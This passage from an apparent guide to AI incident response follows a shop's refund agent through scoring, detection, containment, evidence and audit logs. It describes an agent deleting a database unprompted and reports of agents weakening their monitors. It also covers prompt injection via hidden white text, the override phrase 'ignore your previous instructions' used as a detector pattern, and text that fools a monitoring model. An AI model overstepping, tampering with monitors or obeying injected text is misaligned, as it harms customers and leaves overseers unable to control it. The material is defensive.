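The deletion is only probably an incident under the statute, because the agent used a valid key and it is unclear whether it acted "without lawful authority". If the deletion violated a shop security policy on who may delete records, that is enough to make it an incident. Under CISA's wording, it matters whether the order database counts as part of the AI system or as something the system enables, and the shop probably had the database for years before it had the agent.

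The kettle advice fits worst, although it is the only one of the four that could get somebody electrocuted. Nobody broke in, the shop's data is intact, and the provider was entitled to update its model. Calling the update a loss of integrity would stretch a term that normally refers to improper changes. The advice is hardly a control incident either, because the agent was doing its task of answering customers' questions, but did it badly.

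NIST seems to have noticed this gap. It held a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, covers harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency may add to its incident-response guide a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and possibly a Part B on other AI incidents, which would include the kettle advice.

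Broader definitions already exist. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, uses "AI incident" for both intentional attacks, such as data poisoning, and unintentional failures, such as unauthorised decisions and user error. The Coalition for Secure AI covers all four cases at the shop, but its summary and main text categorise incidents differently. The summary uses four groups, including one for bias and fairness, while the main text uses five based on where the problem arises. A company should choose one set of categories before it starts counting incidents.

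A broad definition can also include trivial events. The coalition's example of a rogue agent is an assistant that closes a curtain because the user said "thanks". Its definition puts this in the same category as the deleted database, so the team can only use a severity score to decide which to deal with first. The agencies' definition would exclude the curtain incident because it requires the action to be significant.

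### Scoring severity

All the guidance calls for a severity score, but there is little agreement on how to calculate it. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to set up severity scoring for control incidents and near-misses. They name what the agent did and how badly it affected internal or external systems as factors, but leave the scores to future work. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests ranking incidents by severity, how far the damage could spread, exposure to regulators and the effect on customers or patients, but does not turn these into a number.

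A simple way to do so is to score each kind of impact separately and use the highest score. Suppose the shop uses a scale from 1 to 5 for physical safety, personal data, money, disruption to the business and legal exposure. The kettle advice might score 5 for safety, 3 for legal exposure and 1 for everything else. Its average of 2.2 would put it well down the queue, but under the highest-score rule it is a 5, and someone responds immediately, even at night. The rule avoids the weakness of the fictitious Australian firm's averaged audit score.

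Rating an incident by its highest score makes top ratings common. If each of the five scores had an independent 10% chance of being a 5, the chance of at least one 5 would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure would be lower, but a team that uses this rule should still reserve 5 for very serious harm. The rule also cannot rank two incidents with the same maximum, such as the kettle advice and a worse incident that scores 5 on everything. The other four scores can break the tie.

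Near-misses need separate treatment because a score based on actual impact would always be low. The failed deletion did no damage because the database was offline. The shop could score what would have happened if the command had gone through, and mark the result as potential harm so that it doesn't inflate the record of actual losses. Responders also have to revise scores as they learn more. The doubled refunds might start as a 2 for money and become a 4 for personal data once someone finds that the agent has been emailing addresses to a stranger.

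### The response team

An incident commander runs the response, decides what to do next and keeps everyone working from the same information. This person doesn't need to be the best engineer. The Coalition for Secure AI gives an example in which the commander shares the work with people in three other roles, and tells organisations to adapt it.

| Task | Incident commander | Model engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
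|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the incident | Answers for it | Does it | Stays informed | Stays informed |
| Investigate the technical cause | Advises | Does it and answers for it | Stays informed | Stays informed |
| Take the model offline | Answers for it | Does it | Advises | Stays informed |
| Speak to people outside | Advises | Stays informed | Answers for it | Does it |
| Write the final review | Answers for it | Does it | Advises | Advises |

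The coalition distinguishes between doing a task and being accountable for it, so that two people don't each assume the other has switched off the agent. One person may hold several roles. At the shop, the developer on call might be both commander and engineer until the owner wakes up.

The table has no column for the security team, although the coalition lists security analysts as team members. This is a serious omission in the case of the leaked addresses. A model engineer can work out why the agent followed the hidden text, but a security analyst is better placed to trace where the data went and whether the attacker has other ways in. The engineer is also accountable for the same technical investigation they conduct. If the cause is the engineer's own careless edit to the agent's instructions, nobody else in the table can insist on a second look. Giving the security team joint charge of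 the investigation would help with both problems.

Lawyers advise before the model goes offline, earlier than many engineers expect, because the company may have contracts that promise a service. They also work out which reporting duties apply. In the National Law Review, Green recommends that lawyers direct some investigations so that the findings keep legal privilege, which protects certain communications from disclosure in court. Privilege could make it harder to share what the team learned, so a company should decide beforehand which findings it wants to protect.

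### Provider and deployer

Even a well-organised team at the shop can control only part of the system. The Coalition for Secure AI splits responsibilities between providers and what it calls consumers, which include deployers like the shop. Providers are responsible for the model's robustness and safety training, the servers it runs on, and its standard guardrails, which are filters that block certain inputs and outputs. Deployers are responsible for the instructions and data they give the model, the filters in their own application, compliance, and detecting incidents.

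Making deployers responsible for detection is reasonable, because the shop will notice doubled refunds long before the provider does. But the shop may not have the records to explain them. If the provider hosts the whole agent, it holds the trajectory, which is the full sequence of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. The deployer holds the logs of the systems the agent acted on. According to the TechRadar article, these logs are independent evidence because the agent doesn't write them. An investigator of the deleted database would need both the provider's records, which might show what led up to the command, and the shop's logs, which would show which records disappeared and which key the agent used.

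Control is also divided between the shop and the provider. The shop can disable the refund tool, cancel the agent's key or switch the agent off, but it cannot repair the model. In the kettle case, only the provider can correct the new version or make the old one available again. The provider can also block a user who writes phishing emails through several deployers' assistants, when each deployer sees only the emails written through its own. But the provider usually cannot cancel a key that the shop issued or restore the shop's database.

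An incident may involve more than two parties. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the May workshop discussed resellers, cloud companies and other vendors that may control the technical records or the means of repair. The participants called for contracts that establish in advance audit rights, duties to report incidents, commitments to provide evidence and clear communication channels. A large bank can probably negotiate such terms, but a small shop will mostly have to accept the provider's standard contract.

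The provider may also hesitate to act. O'Brien and colleagues list harm to the AI company and coordination problems among the disincentives to restricting a deployed model. Withdrawing a model version because of one shop's kettle advice would disrupt every other customer who relies on that version. The shop therefore needs a response it can carry out alone, even if that only means turning off the agent and having staff answer the emails until the provider replies.

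## How does a team prepare for AI incidents and detect them?

To switch off the shop's agent, the person on call has to know which keys it uses, how to cancel them, and whether this needs the owner's permission. Working this out during an incident wastes time, as CISA found with its own systems. On 15 May 2026 a reporter asked the agency about keys to its Amazon cloud accounts that were in a public code repository. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), CISA had no playbook for incidents involving cloud services or GitHub, a site where developers store code, and had to write one during the response. Replacing the keys also took longer than the agency expected, because its systems connect to those of federal and industry partners. Agents use the same kinds of keys, although this problem wasn't specific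 to AI.

### An inventory of agents

Preparation starts with a list of the agents in use. Keeping an inventory is an old practice, and the NSA still recommends one for networks in its 2026 advice on basic security, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). A list of agents also needs each agent's model version, tools and credentials.

Credentials are easy to miss. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, describes what the Amazon Web Services incident response team sees when it helps customers. AI systems create service accounts, keys and access tokens that never appear in the responders' inventories. When an attacker gets hold of one, the responders don't know what it opens, how to cancel it or which part of the business depends on it. Saul recommends giving every such credential a human owner. In July, the shop's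 entry might look like this:

| Field | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer customers' emails and issue refunds |
| Owner | The developer |
| Model version | The successor model, in use since February |
| Tools | Order lookup, refunds, address changes, email |
| Credentials | Order database login, mailbox token, payment key from June |
| Reach | All customers' orders and addresses, payments, supplier accounts |
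| How to cancel access | Steps for each credential and the date of the last test |

To record the agent's reach, the team lists everything each credential opens, whether or not the agent's instructions permit its use. In this case, the team finds that the June key also opens the supplier accounts. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) would also include the systems that act on the agent's output. If the warehouse sends out a new kettle whenever the agent marks an order as damaged, the agent can ship goods without a shipping tool.

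### Least privilege

The team then removes any access the agent doesn't need. This practice, called least privilege, has long been applied to people and ordinary software. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, tells operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Limits on the agent's access therefore have to be outside the model. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others took the same position in comments to NIST. One filing cited attacks that adapted to prompt injection defences and got past them more than 90% of the time (Technology Policy Institute, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026*, 2026).

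At the shop, the harness could limit order lookups to the customer whose email the agent is answering. A hidden instruction to collect other customers' addresses would then fail even if the model followed it.

The first of the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 applies least privilege to agents in training and evaluation. The agencies recommend infrastructure that the operator discards after a single task, and a short list of permitted network destinations that the agent can reach only through a monitored gateway. Operators should also be able to terminate an agent quickly and should block ways for it to persist, such as planted code that restarts it. National Law Review reports that the agencies expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An agent that is stuck on a task might try everything its access key allows, and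 so find excess permissions that an employee might never notice.

### Triggers, playbooks and authority

A trigger is a condition that starts a response without further debate. For an agent that issues refunds, it could be issuing more than twice the usual number in an hour. The team writes the trigger into a playbook. The Coalition for Secure AI's template has headings for detection, severity, containment, eradication and recovery, and communication, which includes messages that managers approve in advance. Apart from the triggers and the technical steps, a playbook for an agent is much like one for a stolen password.

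Authority needs more thought. Saul reports that customers often improvise containment and sometimes do more damage than the attacker, for example by killing an agent halfway through a task and corrupting the records of other systems. He recommends a decision tree for each component that sets out the options, what each would cost the business and who may accept that cost. The shop could start with three options:

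| Action | Cost to the shop | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the refund tool | Customers wait for staff to issue refunds | Person on call |
| Switch off the agent | Staff answer all the email | Person on call, who then phones the owner |
| Take the order database offline | The shop stops selling | Owner or a named deputy |

The plan also has to work for longer than one night. Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) warns that understanding why an AI system failed can take weeks, and recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. The shop should therefore check that its staff could answer all the email for several weeks.

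### Rehearsals

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would respond to an incident talk through an invented one. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding these exercises every quarter, along with hands-on drills. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest a scenario in which hidden instructions in a document make an AI system leak data. CISA used the second of its AI exercises to test a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

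An exercise is more useful if someone records how long decisions take. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* describes an exercise about stolen credentials in which the security team detects the intruder, but the analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. A team that judged this exercise by alert counts would consider it a success.

However, discussion can't show whether the monitoring works. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two infrastructure organisations that asked CISA to attack them. At one, the red team took over several workstations and moved on to other systems without the security staff flagging it. At the other, the staff caught and isolated the first intrusion. The shop could run a small version of this test by emailing its own agent a harmless hidden instruction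 and seeing whether anyone notices.

In the second October practice, the agencies recommend severity scoring, drills and a way for outsiders to report problems. CISA's own incident shows why outsiders need such a channel, since the researcher who found its keys had sent nine emails without getting an answer. The agencies also want a risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment, although one assessment can cover several runs. They want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before work starts. Audits are part of the preparation too. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend that independent external auditors assess an organisation's controls, monitoring and detection.

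Much of this preparation is the same as in conventional security. Microsoft adds that teams still need a culture in which nobody suffers for raising the alarm early. The main additions are new inventory entries and new triggers. Saul says the teams that respond fastest prepared this way. He gives no figures, but his team has handled many such incidents.

### Successful requests

Conventional monitoring looks for malware, odd logins and unusual traffic. In the stolen-password case, a login from a watchlisted address triggered the alert. An attacker who manipulates a chatbot may not produce these signs. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that if a chatbot reveals another user's data, the network records only a successful request (status code 200). The shop's agent would be using its own key from its usual address, so the login records would look normal too.

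Microsoft lists other signals to watch, including unusual patterns in the model's output, a rise in user reports and unexpected behaviour after an update. A company that doesn't collect them may first hear of an incident from customers or social media.

### What to log

Meghnagi and colleagues list five things to record at a minimum. The Coalition for Secure AI adds the time, the model version and an identifier that links related events.

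| Record | Example at the shop | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The customer's email and the agent's instructions | Did someone plant an instruction? |
| Outputs | The agent's reply | What did the customer see? |
| Tool calls | A refund of €35 | What did the agent do? |
| Retrieval queries | A search of the returns policy | Which documents influenced the agent? |
| Identity | The customer and the key the agent used | On whose behalf, and with what access? |

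Responders use these records to reconstruct an incident, so the team must start collecting them before one happens. Saul also recommends keeping them for at least as long as the company usually takes to detect an incident.

An attack can go unnoticed even in complete logs if nobody connects the entries. In the case of the leaked addresses, the agent might open the email with the hidden text, look up the sender's order, look up 40 other people's orders and send one reply. Each lookup is a valid query from an authorised account, and the agent makes thousands of them a day. The mail server, harness and database may also keep separate logs, so no single log contains the whole sequence.

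Tracing solves this by attaching an identifier to the email and passing it to every action that follows. Engineers call each action a span and the linked set a trace. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend OpenTelemetry, a framework for recording traces across different systems. At the shop, the trace would show that one customer's email led to 41 order lookups and an outgoing message. The team could then set an alarm for any email that makes the agent open someone else's order, which it could not do with unconnected database entries. The trace will end at any tool or other agent that does not receive the identifier.

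Recording everything is expensive. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) proposes recording less detail and concentrating on the riskiest deployments. It cites sampling in network monitoring, where a company might log one packet in every 1,000. This works for measuring traffic but is a poor way to find rare harm. If ten actions in a day are harmful, a random sample of one in 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including any of them. The shop would do better to record every refund and sample the routine replies.

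### Three kinds of detector

Meghnagi and colleagues recommend three kinds of detector. The simplest searches for fixed patterns, such as the phrase "ignore your previous instructions". It is fast and cheap to run, but an attacker can get past it by rewording the message. Another is a classifier, which sorts messages by their apparent purpose and so can detect reworded attacks. It costs more to run, and an attacker can write text designed to be misclassified.

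Baseline detectors look for departures from normal behaviour. If the agent usually looks up one order per email, 41 lookups for one email will stand out, regardless of the email's wording. Another warning sign is a burst of refusals followed by a successful request, because someone may have kept rewording a forbidden request until it worked. However, a baseline becomes outdated when the shop changes the agent's instructions or tools. An attack that began before the team measured the baseline may look normal.

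The detectors would probably perform differently on three of the shop's earlier cases:

| Case | Fixed patterns | Classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes the agent leak addresses | Only if the wording is familiar | Probably | Yes, if the agent opens many orders |
| Agent deletes the order database unprompted | Only with a rule about delete commands | Perhaps, if it reads tool calls | Probably |
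| Agent gives dangerous kettle advice | Unlikely | Perhaps, if it checks replies for safety | Unlikely |

A detector that reads only incoming messages would miss the deletion and the kettle advice, since neither starts with a malicious message. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore recommend checking both inputs and outputs and linking the results to tool calls. A customer complaint may still be the fastest way to detect the kettle advice.

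### False alarms

Even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if harm is rare. For example, a large retailer's agents might take 1 million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. If its detector catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, it will raise about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones on an average day, so about 1 alarm in 100 is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the retailer needs about 84 hours of staff time a day.

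Catching every harmful action would barely change this, because there would still be 1,000 false alarms for 10 true ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.001%.

A second check that also catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly passes on only 1% of the false alarms would cut the daily total to about 10 false alarms and 9.8 true ones. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if both use similar models. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used a similar arrangement to reduce the computation its filters needed, with a light check on all traffic and a more intensive one only on what the first flagged. The filters' added computation fell from 23% to about 1%.

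Traces can also reduce alarms. If the retailer's million actions belong to 50,000 tasks of 20 actions each, a detector that judges whole tasks with the same 0.1% false-positive rate will raise about 50 false alarms a day. Judging a task may be harder than judging an action, so the rate might be higher.

At the same rates, a small shop with 1,000 actions a day gets one false alarm a day, which is easy to check, but a real alarm only about every 100 days. By then, whoever checks the alarms may have stopped looking carefully. Security teams already struggle with this, and Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

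### Protecting the monitors

An agent may also interfere with the monitoring, and TechRadar reports that agents have already weakened their own monitors. The third and fourth October practices cover detection and the security of the monitors. Operators should first define what each agent may do and where, then monitor the model, the harness, the host (the machine the agent runs on) and the network. This monitoring should include the agent's reasoning and outputs. The agent must not be able to reach the monitoring processes or the logs. The shop could have its harness send each record to a separate account that the agent can't access with its credentials.

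The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. The shop could add a fake customer record that no real task requires. Any lookup of that record is suspicious, so a canary produces very few false alarms, but it catches only an agent that touches it.

Under the fourth practice, operators should have both people and AI systems attack the monitors to find weaknesses. Operators should also treat whatever a monitor reads as a possible attack on it. If the monitor is a language model, text such as "this task has been approved" in the agent's output might keep it from raising an alert.

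### Identity and access tokens

TechRadar's main criticism of the detection advice is that its four monitoring layers omit identity. The identity layer includes access tokens, which let one application use another without a password. If someone copies the token for the shop's mailbox and uses it from another computer, the agent's model, harness, host and network may all look normal. But the mailbox provider's log would show the same token in use from a new network address.

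The article's author works for a security company, but others with different interests make similar points. Managing non-human identities is the first of Saul's three priorities. Okta, Cloudflare and others said in their comments to NIST that they wanted each agent to have its own credentials, which should carry narrow permissions and be quick to cancel. Separate credentials also help detection, because if two agents share a key, the log can't show which one used it.

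The omission is only partial. ExecutiveGov notes that the October practices refer to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens, and the agencies also recommend limiting access and revoking credentials after an incident. The criticism is fair for the list of monitoring layers, especially for deployers that cannot see inside a hosted agent. But identity monitoring isn't enough on its own. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop warned it can miss prompt injection because the agent is using its own valid credentials.

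### Logging and privacy

The records that help detect an attack also contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. Keeping all of them creates a new target for thieves, but a company that keeps very little may be unable to tell what happened. Microsoft notes that AI systems often keep minimal logs by default to protect users, and recommends resolving this conflict between logging and privacy before an incident. In the National Law Review, Frances Green likewise advises companies to work out in advance how to keep the evidence that the October practices require while meeting their privacy duties.

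Meghnagi and colleagues would treat the logs as an archive of sensitive data, with strict access controls, time limits and masking where possible. If the shop deletes every email address from its logs, it can't tell whose addresses the agent leaked, but if it replaces each address with a consistent code and keeps the key elsewhere, investigators can still follow the data. However, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on workshops and published research, warn that times and details of activity can identify a person even when the code reveals nothing.

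Deciding how long to keep logs is also difficult, because victims may learn of an incident late. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system, and that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. That would leave six days to save the records from the day of the breach. One compromise is to keep short records of times, tools, credentials and trace identifiers for a year, and delete the full text of conversations sooner unless an alarm or complaint requires keeping it. If the shop discovered the address leak after deleting the text, it could still see that one email led to 41 lookups, but not the hidden instruction that caused them.

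## How is an AI agent stopped and its conduct reconstructed?

In the stolen-password case, the responders contained the intruder by disabling one account and ending its session. For malware, they would disconnect the infected machine from the network. Responders can take equivalent steps against an agent, but each step covers less than it would against an intruder.

Isolating a machine works when the harmful program runs only on that machine. The shop's harness runs on a rented server, the model runs on the provider's computers, and the refunds go through the payment company. Disconnecting the server stops that copy of the agent from making new requests, but it doesn't cancel a refund the payment company has already accepted. If the shop runs three copies at busy times, the other two continue. Participants in NIST's May workshop gave a similar warning about isolating a single host, according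 to ExecutiveGov. In their report, they call for more work on "authorization-scoped containment", which restricts what the agent has permission to do, wherever it runs.

Revoking an agent's credentials is the equivalent of disabling an account. It stops every copy of the agent that uses those credentials, but the agent may hold others and may also have passed some access on. Saul (2026) therefore tells teams to catalogue delegation tokens, which let one service act on behalf of another. If the shop cancels only the agent's own key, a token that another service already holds may keep working.

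### Options from mild to severe

Responders have several options between doing nothing and shutting the agent down. The speeds below are rough estimates for a team that has practised each step.

| Option | Speed | Cost to legitimate users | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a user | Minutes | Almost none if the block is precise | The agent, for everyone else |
| Limit the rate of use | Minutes | Delays at busy times | The same harm at a slower pace |
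| Require human approval | Minutes if the harness supports it, otherwise days | A wait until staff are available | Every action that needs no approval |
| Remove one tool | Minutes | Loss of one service | The other tools and any queued actions |
| Revoke credentials | Minutes to hours | Loss of everything that shares the credential | The model, its memory and actions that other services have accepted |
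| Return to an earlier model version | Hours to days, with testing | Loss of the newer version's improvements | Memory, instructions, tools and credentials |
| Shut down | Seconds to minutes | Loss of the whole service | Queued actions, stored memory, separate copies and other agents |

Shutting down the agent is the most severe option but also one of the fastest, so it is tempting to a responder who has just been woken up.

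The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes deployment corrections that give providers similar options. According to Tech Policy Press (2024), a provider that cannot identify abusive users can admit only those it has vetted. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model from the market or delete its components. If a hacking group used a model for phishing, for example, the provider might block the group's accounts, limit everyone's rate of use and restrict the model's ability to act autonomously.

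A rate limit works best when each action does a small amount of harm. If an attacker could get the agent to issue 60 refunds of €100 an hour, the shop would lose €48,000 over an eight-hour night. A limit of five refunds an hour would reduce the loss to €4,000. The same limit on emails would do little to prevent a data leak, because the agent could put the whole customer list in one message.

Human approval can stop a single harmful action, but it takes staff time. If an agent issues 200 refunds a day and each check takes two minutes, staff will spend almost seven hours a day on approvals. They also need to see the customer's email and the exact amount, or they will have only the agent's summary of the case to judge.

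Removing a tool is more precise, provided the agent has no other way to get the same result. If it can run code and read the payment key, it may be able to contact the payment company without the refund tool. Revoking the key prevents this, but the key from June also opens the supplier accounts, so the shop might be unable to order stock until it has a replacement.

Returning to an earlier model version is a suitable response to the dangerous kettle advice, which began with an update. It may not help against hidden instructions, since the older model might follow them too. It also works only if the provider still offers that version. In the meantime, the shop could bar the agent from answering questions about electrical safety by having the harness send them all to staff.

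A shutdown can cause errors. If the agent stops after paying a refund but before marking the order as refunded, it may pay again when restarted. A false note in its memory will still be there after a restart. If the agent has already marked an order as damaged, the warehouse may still ship a replacement kettle. Responders therefore need to check queues, memory and connected agents even after switching off the model.

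### Automatic containment

Participants in the May workshop warned that an agent's failures may unfold faster than people can react, MeriTalk reports. In their October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA therefore recommend a written policy that matches defined scenarios to responses, with infrastructure to enforce it automatically. Practice 6, "Mitigate and Shut Down Undesired Activity", includes automatically stopping the affected trajectories and pausing similar agents, according to National Law Review. It also covers revoking the credentials the agent accessed.

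The scope of an automatic response matters because most alarms are false. The large retailer could hardly run its service if each of its 1,000 daily false alarms shut down every agent. If its detector judged whole tasks and paused only the suspicious ones, about 50 customers a day would wait needlessly. Pausing similar agents needs stronger evidence, because it could stop every agent at a company that runs thousands of copies of the same one.

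The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies also want shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Otherwise an agent that disabled its monitor could keep running unobserved. But under such a policy, an attacker who can crash the monitor can take the shop's agent offline, so the monitor has to be reliable as well as secure.

### Openly released models

A provider can restrict a hosted model because every request passes through its computers. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model elsewhere. The provider can remove the files from its website, but it can't delete existing copies or force their owners to install an update. According to Tech Policy Press, the institute's restrictions are of little or no use for models with published weights. The same problem arises if somebody steals the weights of a closed model.

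This limits the provider more than the deployer. A deployer that runs an open model can still disable tools, revoke keys and switch off its own agent. It can also keep old versions indefinitely, which makes it easier to roll back or to preserve the exact model for an investigation. But it cannot stop a stranger from using another copy to write phishing emails.

### The refund agent at two in the morning

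At 02:00 the shop's alarm goes off because the agent has issued 24 refunds in an hour instead of the usual ten. The developer is on call. The shop's plan lets her disable the refund tool without asking anyone, and she does so at 02:05, before she knows the cause. The agent can still answer questions, but customers owed money will wait until morning.

Saul's decision tree for containment includes the cost of doing nothing. If 14 of the 24 refunds are improper and each is for the maximum of €100, waiting five hours for the owner to wake up could cost another €7,000. She doesn't need to be sure before disabling the tool, because a mistake would only make a few customers wait a night.

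She opens the traces. Fourteen of the emails contain the same paragraph in white text on a white background, invisible to a person but read by the model. It tells the agent that company policy now allows a full refund on request, and to save this policy in its memory. Disabling the refund tool has stopped the payments, but similar text could make the agent change a delivery address or send customer data to outsiders. At 02:15 she pauses all copies of the agent, which keeps their unfinished tasks intact, and phones the owner as the plan requires. She also asks the payment company to hold the 14 refunds, which it would otherwise send at six.

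The payment key can stay in place overnight. The harness holds it, so the model never saw it, and the payment company's log shows no use from any other address. The owner can decide in the morning when to replace it, since doing so will interrupt orders from suppliers. If the log had shown the key in use elsewhere, the developer would have had to cancel it at once.

If the developer had killed the agent at 02:05, she could have lost evidence, as the responders in the stolen-password case would have if they had turned off the server before copying its memory. The harness may hold several things only while it runs:

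- the full text that the model was working from in each unfinished task
- tool requests that were waiting to run
- temporary files the agent had created
- log entries that the harness had not yet sent to the separate account

Cleaning up too early can do as much damage. The emails contain the attacker's instructions, the false policy in memory may explain later refunds to honest customers, and the agent's written instructions may have made the attack easier. Deleting or editing any of these would destroy evidence unless she had saved a copy.

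Preserving evidence is not always worth a delay in stopping the agent. If it had been emailing customers' addresses to a stranger every few seconds, the developer should have stopped it immediately, even if that meant losing evidence.

### What investigators keep

In the conventional procedure described by Security Magazine, responders preserve the network logs and consider making images, which are full copies of the affected computers' storage. They then establish which machines the attacker entered, where the attack came from, and whether anyone took, altered or destroyed data.

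Practice 5, "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence", adds material specific to AI. National Law Review lists the model's weights, intermediate checkpoints (versions saved during training), the environments the agent worked in, and its rejected actions and tool calls. Operators should keep these as far as an investigation needs them. They should also keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's trajectory, including its reasoning.

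Rejected actions are easy to overlook because they did no harm. Suppose the harness blocked a €500 refund at 01:10 and the agent then issued five €100 refunds to the same customer. The blocked request is good evidence that something was working around the limit, but a log of completed refunds would contain only the five permitted payments.

The shop cannot save the weights of a model it rents, so it should ask the provider early on to preserve the version it was using. If the provider deleted a dangerous model as a last resort without keeping a secure copy, such an investigation would be impossible. The operator may also have to keep agent infrastructure that is normally discarded after each task, because it is part of the evidence.

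### Replaying and rerunning

Investigators can often reproduce a fault in an ordinary program by giving it the same input. ExecutiveGov reports that this is difficult with AI systems because they may produce different outputs under similar conditions. A model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random. The provider may have changed the model since the incident, and the agent's memory and the order database will have changed too.

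A rerun is also less likely to match the original when the task is long. If an agent has a 90% chance of repeating each of ten steps, it has only about a 35% chance of repeating them all. The failure itself may also be rare. If a hidden instruction works 3% of the time, there is about a 54% chance that the failure will not appear in any of 20 reruns.

Investigators therefore replay the logs, going through the recorded steps in order with the saved model outputs and tool results rather than running the model again. For each refund, the developer can see the email, the instructions, the contents of memory, the model's request and the payment company's response. She can find the step where the false policy first entered memory and every later task that used it.

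Rerunning the task is still useful for testing a suspected cause. The developer could run copies of the agent on the suspicious email 100 times with a fake refund tool, then repeat the test with the hidden text removed. If the agent issues 30 refunds with the text and none without it, the text is very probably the cause.

### What the agent could reach

A replay covers only what the logs captured. The investigators also need to know what the agent could have done, because it may have acted through a route that the harness didn't record, or someone else may have used its access. They start from the inventory and compare the harness's records with those of each connected service. At the shop, they might find the following:

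| Access | Harness record | Other record | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 24 refunds | The payment company lists the same 24 | The records agree |
| Order database | 31 lookups | The database logged 71 | 40 lookups need an explanation |
| Supplier accounts | No use | The suppliers' login records show none | Probably no use |
| Delivery addresses | No changes | No separate log | Unknown |

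The 40 extra lookups could mean that the harness lost some records or that someone else has the database login. Until the team knows which, it should treat those customers' data as exposed and replace the login. The lack of any record of a changed delivery address is weak evidence that none was changed, because nothing independent would have recorded it. The team could check by comparing the current addresses with a backup.

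Practice 5 also extends the investigation to similar agents, which may have taken part in the incident or may share the same weakness. If the shop uses the same harness for an agent that answers suppliers, the developer should search that agent's mailbox for the hidden paragraph too.

### The agent's own account

If investigators ask the agent why it issued the refunds, the model writes a new answer from whatever records the harness gives it. The answer may be a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the original decision, and the false policy in the agent's memory could influence it. TechRadar advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence. The recorded reasoning is more useful because the model wrote it before acting, but it may still leave out what determined the action.

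The agent's account can provide leads. If it mentions a change of policy, the developer can search the emails and memory for one.

According to National Law Review, the agencies want people to verify the key facts and models from a different family than the original to cross-check them. This is sensible because models from the same family may share training data and therefore weaknesses, so one may miss the other's mistakes. A model from another family may still share some of those weaknesses.

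The attacker's text could manipulate the reviewing model, as it could a monitor, so the shop should give that model no tools and clearly mark the logs as evidence. A person can then use the original records to check the few facts that matter most, such as who received money and whose data left the shop.

### Auditable agents

All of this depends on investigators having adequate records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what those records need to contain. The paper uses "auditing" to mean reconstructing an agent's behaviour from trustworthy evidence, which is closer to an incident investigation than to a yearly security audit. In its example, an agent reads customer records and sends an email that discloses information it shouldn't. An investigator then has to establish what happened, whether it broke a policy and who or what was responsible.

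They write the investigator's verdict as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*). Here *s* is the action, *c* its context, *ν* the finding of compliance or violation, *r* the responsible component or chain of components, and *σ* the protection of the record against tampering. Each element requires one of five properties, which the shop's records could lack in different ways:

| Dimension | Question | Possible failure at the shop |
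|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a refund but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier attempt that the harness blocked |
| Policy checkability | Can an investigator decide whether it broke a rule? | The log doesn't record staff approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log names the refund tool but not the agent that requested it |
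| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Anyone with the database password can edit the log |

A missing field can make a question unanswerable however long the log is. If the shop's log records every amount and date but no staff approvals, it can't show whether a €150 refund complied. Nian and colleagues call this result "undecidable", as distinct from compliance or violation. They analyze only rules that software can check, so their analysis doesn't cover whether a customer deserved a refund.

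The integrity of an agent's log can be graded on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can alter the log unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry is linked to the one before by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so a change to one entry breaks the later links. At level 3, digital signatures also let an outsider verify the log without trusting the system that produced it. Signatures matter because someone who controls an entire unsigned log could change an entry and recompute all the later hashes.

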